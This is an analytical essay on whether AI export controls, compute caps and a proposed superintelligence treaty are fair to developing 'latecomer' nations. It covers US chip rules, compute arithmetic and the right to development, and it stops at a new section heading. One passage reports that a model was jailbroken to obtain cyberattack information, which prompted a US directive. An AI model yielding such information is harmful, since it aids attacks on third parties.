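# Fairness to latecomer nations in restrictions on AI

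## What the fairness complaint says and the ideas it rests on

Restrictions on AI limit which countries, companies or people may build or obtain powerful AI systems. An export control is a national law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. The United States applies such controls to advanced AI chips. A compute cap would limit the computing power used for one AI model, or the number of chips a company or country may hold. A non-proliferation treaty for AI, so far only proposed, would have most states promise never to build the most capable systems. All of these restrictions come after a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, have already built such systems. Latecomer nations are countries that had no frontier AI industry (firms working on the most capable models of the day) when a restriction took effect. Most belong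 to the Global South, a loose grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific with differing interests in AI.

In its strongest form, the complaint is that the leading countries built their AI industries without any limit. Their firms bought as many chips as they could pay for, trained models of any size they liked, and gathered data from the whole world, including from countries that now face the limit. The leaders secured the income, the military advantage and the power to set standards, then concluded that the activity is dangerous and proposed to stop it at roughly the point they have reached. A latecomer did nothing to create the danger and had no say in the rule, yet it loses an option that the leaders used freely, and its people have the least to fall back on.

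A defender of restriction can accept all of that history. Suppose that a model above a certain size would let its holder start a pandemic, or that its makers could not control it. Each additional builder would then add to a risk that people everywhere bear, including the latecomer's own citizens, and the existence of earlier models would not make the next one safer. That risk may justify limiting everyone, regardless of who built such models first.

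This is a good reply, but it proves less than people who use it sometimes want. It works only if the danger is real and the limit reduces it. It supports a limit on *everyone*, so a rule that stops newcomers while the leaders carry on needs a further argument. It also leaves open who should bear the burden of the limit, so a latecomer may still have a fair claim even after conceding that nobody should build what the limit forbids.

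Governments have made the general complaint for decades and have recently extended it to AI. In September 2026 the foreign ministers of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, protested in their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) that inequitable trading and technological systems persist. A month later China's deputy UN representative, Sun Lei, called unilateral sanctions "inimical to development" and asked for faster technology transfer to close the AI divide, according to Xinhua's *China calls for stronger global cooperation to advance right to development* (2026). China is the target of the best-known chip controls, but it is an awkward spokesman for this complaint because it has a frontier AI industry of its own, and a rule that suited it might do little for Uganda or Bolivia.

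UN votes show how widespread this sympathy is. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 127 to 14, with 38 abstentions, against unilateral economic measures used to coerce developing countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. States are more evenly divided on AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a UN committee passed a draft on AI governance in November 2026 by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. Several objectors complained about procedure, so the AI vote is a poor measure of opinion on fairness.

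### What the restrictions measure

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and specialised chips supply most of it. Engineers measure the work of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.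 Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so the frontier moves as models improve, while a cap written in FLOP stays fixed. A cap that restricted only a handful of firms in one year may restrict a mid-sized country's national laboratory a few years later.

### Kicking away the ladder

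The standard image for the complaint comes from the German economist Friedrich List. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), he described it as a common trick that whoever reaches the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". Britain had protected its manufacturers with tariffs and shipping laws for generations, then urged free trade on countries with younger industries. List thought that Germany and the United States needed the same protection until their industries could compete, and he read the British advice as an attempt, conscious or not, to deny it to them.

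Ha-Joon Chang, a South Korean economist then at Cambridge, took up the image in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), arguing that almost every rich country had used policies that rich countries now discourage or forbid through trade agreements and loan conditions. By his figures, average tariffs on manufactured goods were 45–55% in Britain in 1820 and 40–50% in the United States in 1875. He makes the same argument about patents. Switzerland had virtually no patent law until 1888, and the Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869 and had none until 1912. During those years, firms in both countries copied freely from abroad.

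Douglas Irwin, an economic historian at Dartmouth College, accepted much of the history in a 2004 review but rejected the inference Chang drew from it. Chang had found tariffs in countries that grew rich but had not checked whether countries that stayed poor had them too. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether protection helped, did nothing, or slowed growth that had other causes. In his own work on the United States, Irwin points to population growth and capital accumulation, and tariffs may have hindered capital accumulation by making imported machinery more expensive. His findings on American tinplate are more mixed. The 1890 tariff brought the industry forward by about a decade, but its cost to consumers probably exceeded the gain.

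Irwin's objection seriously weakens the ladder argument's charge of harm, but not its charge of hypocrisy, since the leading countries did use the policies. Showing harm requires evidence that the forbidden policies would have worked. For AI, that means evidence that a poor country would develop faster if it could train large models or buy the chips to do so. Few dispute that more compute makes models more capable, but whether training them at home makes a country richer is a separate question.

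People who borrow the ladder phrase also tend to overlook that List and Chang defended a country's right to keep foreign goods out, whereas a country under a chip control wants to import them. Chang's history includes a closer precedent. Britain forbade skilled workers to emigrate from 1719 until the 1820s and banned the export of much textile machinery until the 1840s. The bans did not fully work. Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton trade in an English mill, sailed for America in 1789 and helped to build a working mill in Rhode Island largely from memory. But the bans were meant only to protect British industry, and nobody thought that textile machinery in America endangered people in Britain. Defenders of AI restrictions do claim that kind of danger, so the ladder comparison cannot by itself settle whether the restrictions are fair.

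### The right to development

The complaint also has a legal form. On 4 December 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against, and Britain, Japan and West Germany were among those abstaining. Mussi (2026), in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, traces the idea to newly independent states of the 1960s and 1970s, which had found that political independence did not bring economic independence.

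Four articles matter most for a latecomer:

- Article 1 defines an inalienable right of "every human person and all peoples" to take part in, contribute to and enjoy development. It ties this right to self-determination, including sovereignty over natural resources.
- Article 2 gives states both a right and a duty to make national development policies, which must aim at the well-being of the whole population and a fair distribution of the benefits.
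- Article 3 makes states responsible for conditions in which people can realise the right, and obliges them to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development".
- Article 4 adds a duty to take steps, alone and together, towards international development policies, and calls for cooperation that provides developing countries with "appropriate means and facilities".

A government that objects to a chip embargo would cite Article 3 and call the embargo an obstacle to development. It could also cite Article 2, since choosing to build an AI industry is a development policy. Supporters of the embargo could answer that Article 2 requires such policies to serve the well-being of the population, which does not amount to a right to any particular industry.

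Whether the Declaration binds anyone has long been disputed. A General Assembly declaration is not a treaty, and Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* that some Western states resist treating the right to development as binding custom. Mussi points out that the only treaty containing the right is the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. States also disagree about what the right would require, especially whether it obliges rich countries to give more aid or to reform the world economy. Some scholars find the text too abstract to yield definite duties, while the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, which advises the Human Rights Council, thinks the main features are clear enough from Article 1. But when the Expert Mechanism spelled out the duty to cooperate in 2025, it did not set a minimum level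 of aid or divide the responsibility among states, which lends some support to the sceptics.

A draft covenant would turn the Declaration into a treaty. A UN working group adopted the final draft in July 2023, and the Human Rights Council sent it to the General Assembly for negotiation. The important clause for AI restrictions is Article 10, which would prohibit a state from directly impairing the right to development. The official commentary extends this prohibition to foreseeable effects outside the state's territory, so it might well cover a chip control. Another clause would let people ask an expert body to comment when states fail to cooperate, including states that had not joined the treaty. But the body could only comment and recommend, and Mussi finds no explicit duty in the draft to transfer resources.

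The covenant had still not been adopted by early December 2026. In November 2024, a General Assembly committee passed a resolution that took note of the plan to negotiate it, by 129 votes to 25 with 30 abstentions, according to the Third World Network (TWN), an advocacy group. China asked for progress on a convention at the anniversary meeting in September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*), and a Chinese foundation was still calling for faster drafting and adoption on 4 December (Xinhua, 2026, *Report highlights right to development, calls for global cooperation*). Mussi calls the draft's future uncertain. For now, the right to development gives latecomers a respectable argument, but those outside Africa have no treaty to enforce it.

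Kriebitz and colleagues have gone furthest in applying the right to AI. They argue that trade restrictions that shut nations out of AI can count as an obstacle to human rights, and they ask whether some models will become so basic that exclusion from them amounts to a violation. They also say that the right is conditional and that its use must take account of harm. This allows for the security reply, but they do not say how much harm, or how likely, would justify limiting the right.

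### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Environmental law allows states to accept a shared limit while carrying unequal burdens. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), every state shares a duty, but how much it owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. In Principle 7 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, developed countries acknowledge a special responsibility on both grounds, citing the pressure they put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command". Article 3 of the UN climate convention of the same year refers to common but differentiated responsibilities "and respective capabilities", and calls on developed countries to take the lead. The United States stated for the record at Rio that it accepted a leadership role but no legal liability.

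Climate treaties have treated the two grounds differently. Ray (2021), in *Common but Different Futures*, recounts how the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 put the principle into practice but avoided explicitly appealing to past emissions, because wealthier countries objected. As China, India, Brazil and South Africa grew, they came under more pressure to cut emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 then dropped Kyoto's fixed division of countries and let each state set its pledge according to its national circumstances. A country that is a latecomer when a treaty begins may no longer be one twenty years later.

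Proposals to apply CBDR to AI have been modest so far. Ray suggests that developing countries explore it for the *climate* impact of AI, such as emissions from data centres. Kriebitz and colleagues cite it as a model of law that allows for unequal starting points. Civil-society groups have asked for it in AI governance more broadly.

The "capabilities" half applies easily to AI, since rich states can pay more for testing, inspection or compensation. The "contribution" half is harder to apply. Climate negotiators could allow poor countries to go on emitting for a time because greenhouse gases accumulate and a poor country's extra tonne does little damage. If the fear about AI is that one training run could cause a catastrophe, a looser limit for latecomers would defeat the purpose. Any special treatment for them would then have to take the form of money, access or a share in decisions.

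### Being kept poor, kept behind or kept dependent

Speakers who call AI restrictions unfair often run three complaints together, and each calls for its own remedy.

A restriction keeps a country poor if its people live worse than they would have without it, with fewer diagnoses, lower harvests and weaker schools. Cheap access to models built elsewhere might resolve this complaint completely, and a restriction that leaves such access alone may never cause it. Some of the deprivation has other causes. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, report that about 600 million Africans had no electricity in 2022, and no chip licence would have changed that.

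A country is kept behind if it stays below others in capability, and hence in bargaining power, even while it grows richer. Effoduh and colleagues put Africa's share of world data-centre capacity below 1%, though the continent has 18% of the world's people. A cap that froze national stocks of chips would make that gap permanent. Access to foreign models does not address this complaint. A stricter limit on the leading countries would, but it might make no poor person better off, so a reader who cares only about absolute living standards will see little point in it.

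A country kept dependent relies on capacity that someone else controls. Even if it is rich and uses technology close to the frontier, its hospitals may run on a model that a foreign company or ministry can withdraw. The objection is to that power, even if nobody ever exercises it. Effoduh and colleagues note that some scholars use the term "digital colonialism" to describe firms from rich countries extracting data and leaving little benefit behind. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, warned a UN inquiry that market concentration may hinder the local innovation that developing countries need to shape their own digital transformation. Binding supply terms would help, as would open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

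The remedies can conflict. Subsidised access to an American or Chinese model relieves poverty but deepens dependence. A home-built model under a global cap gives independence, but perhaps with a loss of performance that a poor country would rather not accept. In November 2026, Cuba told the UN committee that developing countries needed a role in creating AI, using it and setting its rules. Few restrictions or compensation schemes could deliver all of these together.

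To judge a restriction, or to draft one, it helps to take the questions in this order:

1. Describe the restriction: who loses access, to what, and who is exempt.
2. Check its effect on development.
3. Test the security reason for it.
4. Choose whose claims to compare, those of nations or of individuals.
5. Weigh what early developers already hold.
6. Divide the limit among countries.
7. Assign the bill.
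8. Set the terms of access and a date for review.

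## Reading an export control: who is cut off, from what, and who is exempt

News reports usually describe an export control as a ban on a country. The legal test may be something else, such as where a buyer has its headquarters, which passport a user holds or how many chips stand in one building. Six questions bring out most of what a judge of fairness needs to know:

1. What does the measure limit? It may cover chips, computing power rented over the internet, a model's weights (its trained parameters) or the use of a finished model. A country with no data centres might barely notice a chip control but suffer badly from a ban on using models.
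2. Whom does it bind? A control can follow the destination of the goods, the home country of a company or the nationality of a person, and these often pick out different people.
3. Whom does it exempt? Two neighbours with the same chips may face different rules because one has an American parent company.
4. What happens to existing holdings? A rule may leave past purchases alone, require a fresh licence for them or cut them off.
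5. How does a country get off the list? There may be a published test, a private negotiation or no route at all.
6. When does the rule end? Some rules carry a date. Others last until the government that made them changes its mind.

Three American measures from 2025 and 2026 give very different answers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. A summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), explains that the rule started from a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. What a country could buy in practice depended on the exceptions.

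The exceptions sorted countries into three tiers, described in *The AI Diffusion Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Tier 1 consisted of 18 allies, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy freely. Tier 3 held the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran and Myanmar, whose applications BIS would refuse by default. Tier 2 held all other countries, including nearly every latecomer but also Israel, Switzerland, Poland and Portugal, so the tiers did not neatly separate rich countries from poor ones.

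Each tier 2 country received an allocation of about 790 million TPP to last until the end of 2027. Dividing by the TPP of one H100 turns this into chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Using an unrounded TPP, CSIS calculates 49,901 chips, which it estimates would cost roughly $1.25 billion. This number of chips was the same for every country regardless of population, which came to about one for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 27 Estonians.

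A tier 2 country's allocation of 50,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. CSIS reads the rule as an attempt to keep tier 2 at least a generation behind the frontier, which it places at 10²⁶ FLOP. The allocation alone would not have kept a country that far behind if it pooled every chip, though most countries would have spread theirs over many buyers. CSIS also calculates that the allocation would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and presents this as a shrinking cap. The lower number is a little misleading, because the chips' total performance stays the same. But the country's share of the world's computing power does shrink, because tier 1 countries could go on buying better chips without limit.

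A tier 2 country could also receive more chips than its allocation, because companies could qualify separately. A US company with a special authorisation could build in tier 2 if it kept at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States, at least 75% in tier 1 countries overall, and no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country. A company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in a country whose own allocation was 50,000. The percentages were not hard for the industry as a whole to meet. According to CSIS, the United States already had more than half of AI data-centre capacity, and tier 1 more than three-quarters.

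A company from a tier 2 country could apply for a similar authorisation and install up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. It had to meet strict security requirements, satisfy four US departments and show that it was cutting its supply ties with China. BIS "strongly encouraged" it to obtain an assurance between the two governments first. So the allocation of 50,000 mainly limited buyers without US approval. Very small orders, of up to 1,699 H100s, were also exempt. They needed only a notification and did not count towards the country's total.

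The control on weights covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, except those whose weights anyone could download. It applied to models trained abroad if the training ran on hardware subject to US export controls. A laboratory in a tier 2 country that trained a closed model this large on imported chips would therefore have come under American export law when it sent the weights abroad.

Defenders of the rule replied that it would affect only a handful of countries, since few others had any prospect of using up their allocation. CSIS answers that telling a country it was never going to win is different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". This is a fair defense of the complaint about being kept behind, but it does little to show that the rule would have made anyone poorer.

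Nobody ever had to follow the allocations. BIS had given exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply. That month, after industry and US partners protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed on the books, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026.

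Rescinding the Diffusion Rule did not help everybody. Before 2025, buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia needed a licence for any advanced chip. The Diffusion Rule would have let them buy some without one, but the November rule restored the older requirement.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The measure that replaced the Diffusion Rule has a narrower target. Chinese companies could not import the best American chips, but they could rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round the controls on shipments. The rule contains two controls, one that depends on the customer and one that depends on the country.

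The customer control applies anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China. The same sum as before gives the threshold in chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

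Running at 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need just over a year to complete 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business computing but not training models near the frontier. Operators cannot stay under it by splitting a customer's work among buildings, because BIS adds up data centres that share a workload. The embargo list also extends well beyond China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries on it, including Cuba and Sudan, so a Sudanese start-up faces the same threshold as Alibaba, although nobody designed the rule with Sudan in mind.

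The country control requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these five countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, meaning chips sold there may end up somewhere else.

Buyers and users with a US headquarters, and local subsidiaries of a US parent, are exempt from the five-country licence as long as the exporter reports the sale. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the result as a two-tier market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can go on importing chips into Singapore, while a Singaporean operator must apply for a licence. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) describes a similar advantage for American cloud firms in Thailand. American operators are still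 subject to the customer control, so they cannot use the exemption to sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. A narrow exception also covers online retail and social media, including services such as TikTok's local operations.

Data centres already serving Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers later changes of use, even if the chips' present owner had no part in the original purchase. Garekar reports that renting computing power to Chinese companies was not illegal before the rule, but Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier arrangements. The US government may therefore consider some operators to have been in breach already.

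Companies in the five countries can apply for licences, but it is much less clear how a country gets off the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for never explaining Brazil's inclusion, and guesses that the cause is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a data centre. Without knowing why it was listed, a government can hardly know what would get it removed. The rule also has no fixed end date. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual prior consultation, and is taking comments until 19 January 2027 with the rule already in force.

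### How the five countries responded

Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, has commented the most. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted Washington to clarify the licences and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). By 1 December he was asking the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. Malaysia had no proper records of its own and was struggling to enforce the rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

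The same day, the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he would accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. This condition covers chips that Malaysia manufactures, whereas the five-country licence covers chips that it imports, so the bargaining has evidently spread beyond the November rule. Anwar told parliament that "we have no other choice" if the country wants to advance its semiconductor industry. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that on 6 December he called the restrictions "quite worrying", said they could affect tens of thousands of workers, and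 was seeking a common position among South-East Asian governments.

Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies using the country to evade foreign export controls, and were exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has since called American claims that Singapore has excess capacity "misguided and wrong", in the words of a Straits Times headline. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that a US official nevertheless praised the country's cooperation on 1 December.

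Brazil's government began by assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação di chips* (2026). It has a direct interest because the licences could affect its planned purchase of a supercomputer, as Queiroz (2026) notes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*. Thailand's central bank conditionally forecast a limited impact, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). Indonesia appears to have said little in public.

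None of this sounds much like the UN debates on coercive economic measures. Perhaps these governments accept the American worry about smuggling, or perhaps they need the chips too badly to argue. Anwar's remark suggests the second, at least for Malaysia. They also have more to bargain with than most latecomers, because American companies want to build in Malaysia and Singapore. A poorer country on such a list could not count on that interest.

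### The directive of 12 June 2026

Neither chip rule would stop somebody in Jakarta or São Paulo from using an American model over the internet, but an order in June 2026 did so for nearly three weeks. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a smaller group of users. On 12 June the company received an export control directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees.

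The order applied equally to a British user in London, an Indian engineer in California and a student in Nairobi, with no tiers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order left Americans free to keep using the models, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone that same day, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies shows the practical difficulty. Many people reach a model only through an employer's internal tools, a sales platform or an automated agent, and the developer may know only which company is paying. If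 a foreign employee of an American firm can reach the model by any of these routes, the law may treat that as an export, so a developer that cannot tell its users' nationalities can be sure of excluding foreigners only by excluding everyone.

The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, and objected that the flaws it had exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. This is the company's own account, and it had a great deal to lose in the dispute. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a timeline from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about how to conduct a cyberattack, and that this led to the directive.

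Access returned in stages, starting with American institutions. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies. Everyone else waited until Anthropic had added new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The new safeguards block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model. They limit what users may do with Fable 5, and nationality no longer matters. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so foreign users temporarily lost access only to the best model.

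### The three measures compared

| Question | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 | Directive of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it limit? | Chips, and weights of the largest closed models | Chips, and large-scale computing for firms from embargoed countries | Use of two models |
| Whom does it bind? | Most countries, by tier | Buyers in five countries; data centres anywhere with large customers from embargoed countries | All foreign nationals; in practice, everyone |
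| Whom does it exempt? | 18 allies, small orders, published weights | Buyers with a US parent, from the five-country licence only | US nationals, on paper |
| What happens to existing holdings? | Chips already installed stay | 90 days to license existing services | Access ends the same day |
| What is the way out? | Authorisation for individual companies | Licences for individual companies | New safeguards by the developer |
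| When does it end? | Allocations to end of 2027; never enforced | No fixed date | Lifted after 18 days |

The US government wrote all three measures alone, and American companies or institutions fared better than foreign ones under each, if only because they regained access first. Relief comes mainly through companies: a data-centre operator seeks an authorisation, an importer applies for a licence, or a developer changes its model. A country without a large technology firm therefore has no obvious applicant to make its case. The foreign users of Fable 5 had to wait while Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled the matter.

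The three measures differ most in how much a country could lose at short notice. The Diffusion Rule would have slowed future purchases but left every installed chip running. The November rule can force an existing data centre to stop part of its business within three months. The June directive cut off a working service within hours, without warning its users. A latecomer deciding whether to buy chips or rent a foreign model therefore has a reason to pay somewhat more for the chips, even if the rented model is better.

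## Reading a proposed global limit: what it freezes and for whom

Global limits on AI so far exist only as drafts and proposals. They would bind many countries, sometimes including the leading ones, so a latecomer needs to know who would have to stop first and what everyone could keep. Most use one or more of three designs.

A ceiling bars anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. It restricts only developers able to reach it, so the leading laboratories have to stop scaling up while latecomers can continue. The effect on the leaders depends on how high the ceiling is. If it were set at ten times the compute used to train the largest existing model, it would not restrict them at first.

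A freeze on holdings lets each country keep its chips or models but add no more. If one country has a million advanced chips and another has a thousand, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1 for as long as the freeze lasts. The freeze hurts countries that were about to expand and rewards those that bought early. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips beforehand, which poor countries can hardly afford to do.

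A club supplies chips to members that accept its conditions and refuses everyone else. A latecomer can join, so its position depends on how burdensome the conditions are and who writes them.

### A draft that uses all three

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide a full treaty text with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and they fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards it, potentially for decades. These are its main numerical limits:

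| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Keeping chips together or networked | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Monitored facilities only |

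This ceiling is low enough that the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed it sixfold. Leading developers were already above it when the draft appeared, so laboratories in the United States and China would have to stop training new frontier models immediately. Scher and colleagues accept that this would give up the American lead. The largest legal training run would take roughly 1,000 H100s about a month at 40% of peak speed. Those chips would cost about $30 million at the price Scher and colleagues quote, which many countries could afford even if they could not pay for a frontier model today.

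Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review and use only techniques from an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to consent in writing. A Kenyan university training a mid-sized Swahili model might therefore need permission from Washington and Beijing. The 16-chip threshold is also strict, at about 250,000 TPP, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold for Chinese customers in the American rule of November 2026.

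The draft's rules for existing models are much looser. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and all of them could stay in use. One reason is that developers had already released the weights of many, and nobody could stop people from running them. American and Chinese firms could therefore keep selling their existing models, while newcomers could not train equally capable ones. Latecomers would still benefit from the open-weight models. The treaty's technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, unless a member of the governing council vetoed them.

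That council, initially just the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit is meant to allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". Replacements would naturally go to countries that already have chips, so a country with few would depend on its share of the expansion. The article gives no rule for dividing that expansion. In practice, the limit could come close to freezing each country's chip holdings.

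Members of the club could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval. A latecomer that joined could therefore buy chips but would have little prospect of learning to make them. A country that stayed out could still rent computing power in a member country, though Scher and colleagues mention banning that too if necessary. If it tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project.

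The proposal's case for binding every country rests on how quickly others would catch up. It estimates that an American pause alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries a couple of years before somebody else did. A country with no large data centre is unlikely to catch up on its own, but a company facing a ban at home could move there, which gives even a cautious drafter some reason to include that country.

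### The arithmetic of catching up

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. If the ceiling stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, a run at the ceiling after *t* years would match a present-day run of

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP

If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ × 27, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching a present-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the CSIS figure for the frontier, would take about 4.2 years. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, it would take just over one year.

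The leading laboratories would have the better methods too, but their new models would be under the same limit, and they could retrain their old ones only a little. A latecomer could therefore catch up with the models the treaty had left in use. It would need access to the new methods, though, and firms may keep their best ones secret.

The draft closes this route by restricting research that would significantly improve general-purpose models or sharply reduce the compute they need, along with the design of better AI chips. Where the technical body prohibits such work outright, members may not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted.

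Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they regret the need for it, but they see a need because the same arithmetic applies to dangerous models. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, then in three years 16 unmonitored H100s could do the work of 432 today. Eventually an ordinary home computer would be enough, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at that rate.

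A ceiling on compute alone would not stop this research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett examined 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the hardware needed to develop each one. About half could have been developed on eight H100s. The true share may be lower, because his estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. But eight H100s cost about $250,000 at the price in the treaty draft, so the research ban would take away a kind of frontier work that a university in a poorer country could afford.

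Without a research ban, negotiators would have to keep lowering the compute ceiling, to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years, and latecomers would be no better off. Any treaty that tries to freeze capability must somehow prevent latecomers from catching up.

A latecomer can fairly reply that if a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is safe enough to keep running, a new one of equal ability ought to be safe enough to build. Defenders of the draft can answer that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They can add that methods good enough to match the old frontier on small hardware would let a developer with more hardware go far beyond it. The second point is strong, but it concerns new methods and does not rule out letting a newcomer repeat an old training run, with old methods, under inspection. The draft's exception for safe activities might cover this,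 although its examples are much narrower.

### A ban on using the leaders' models

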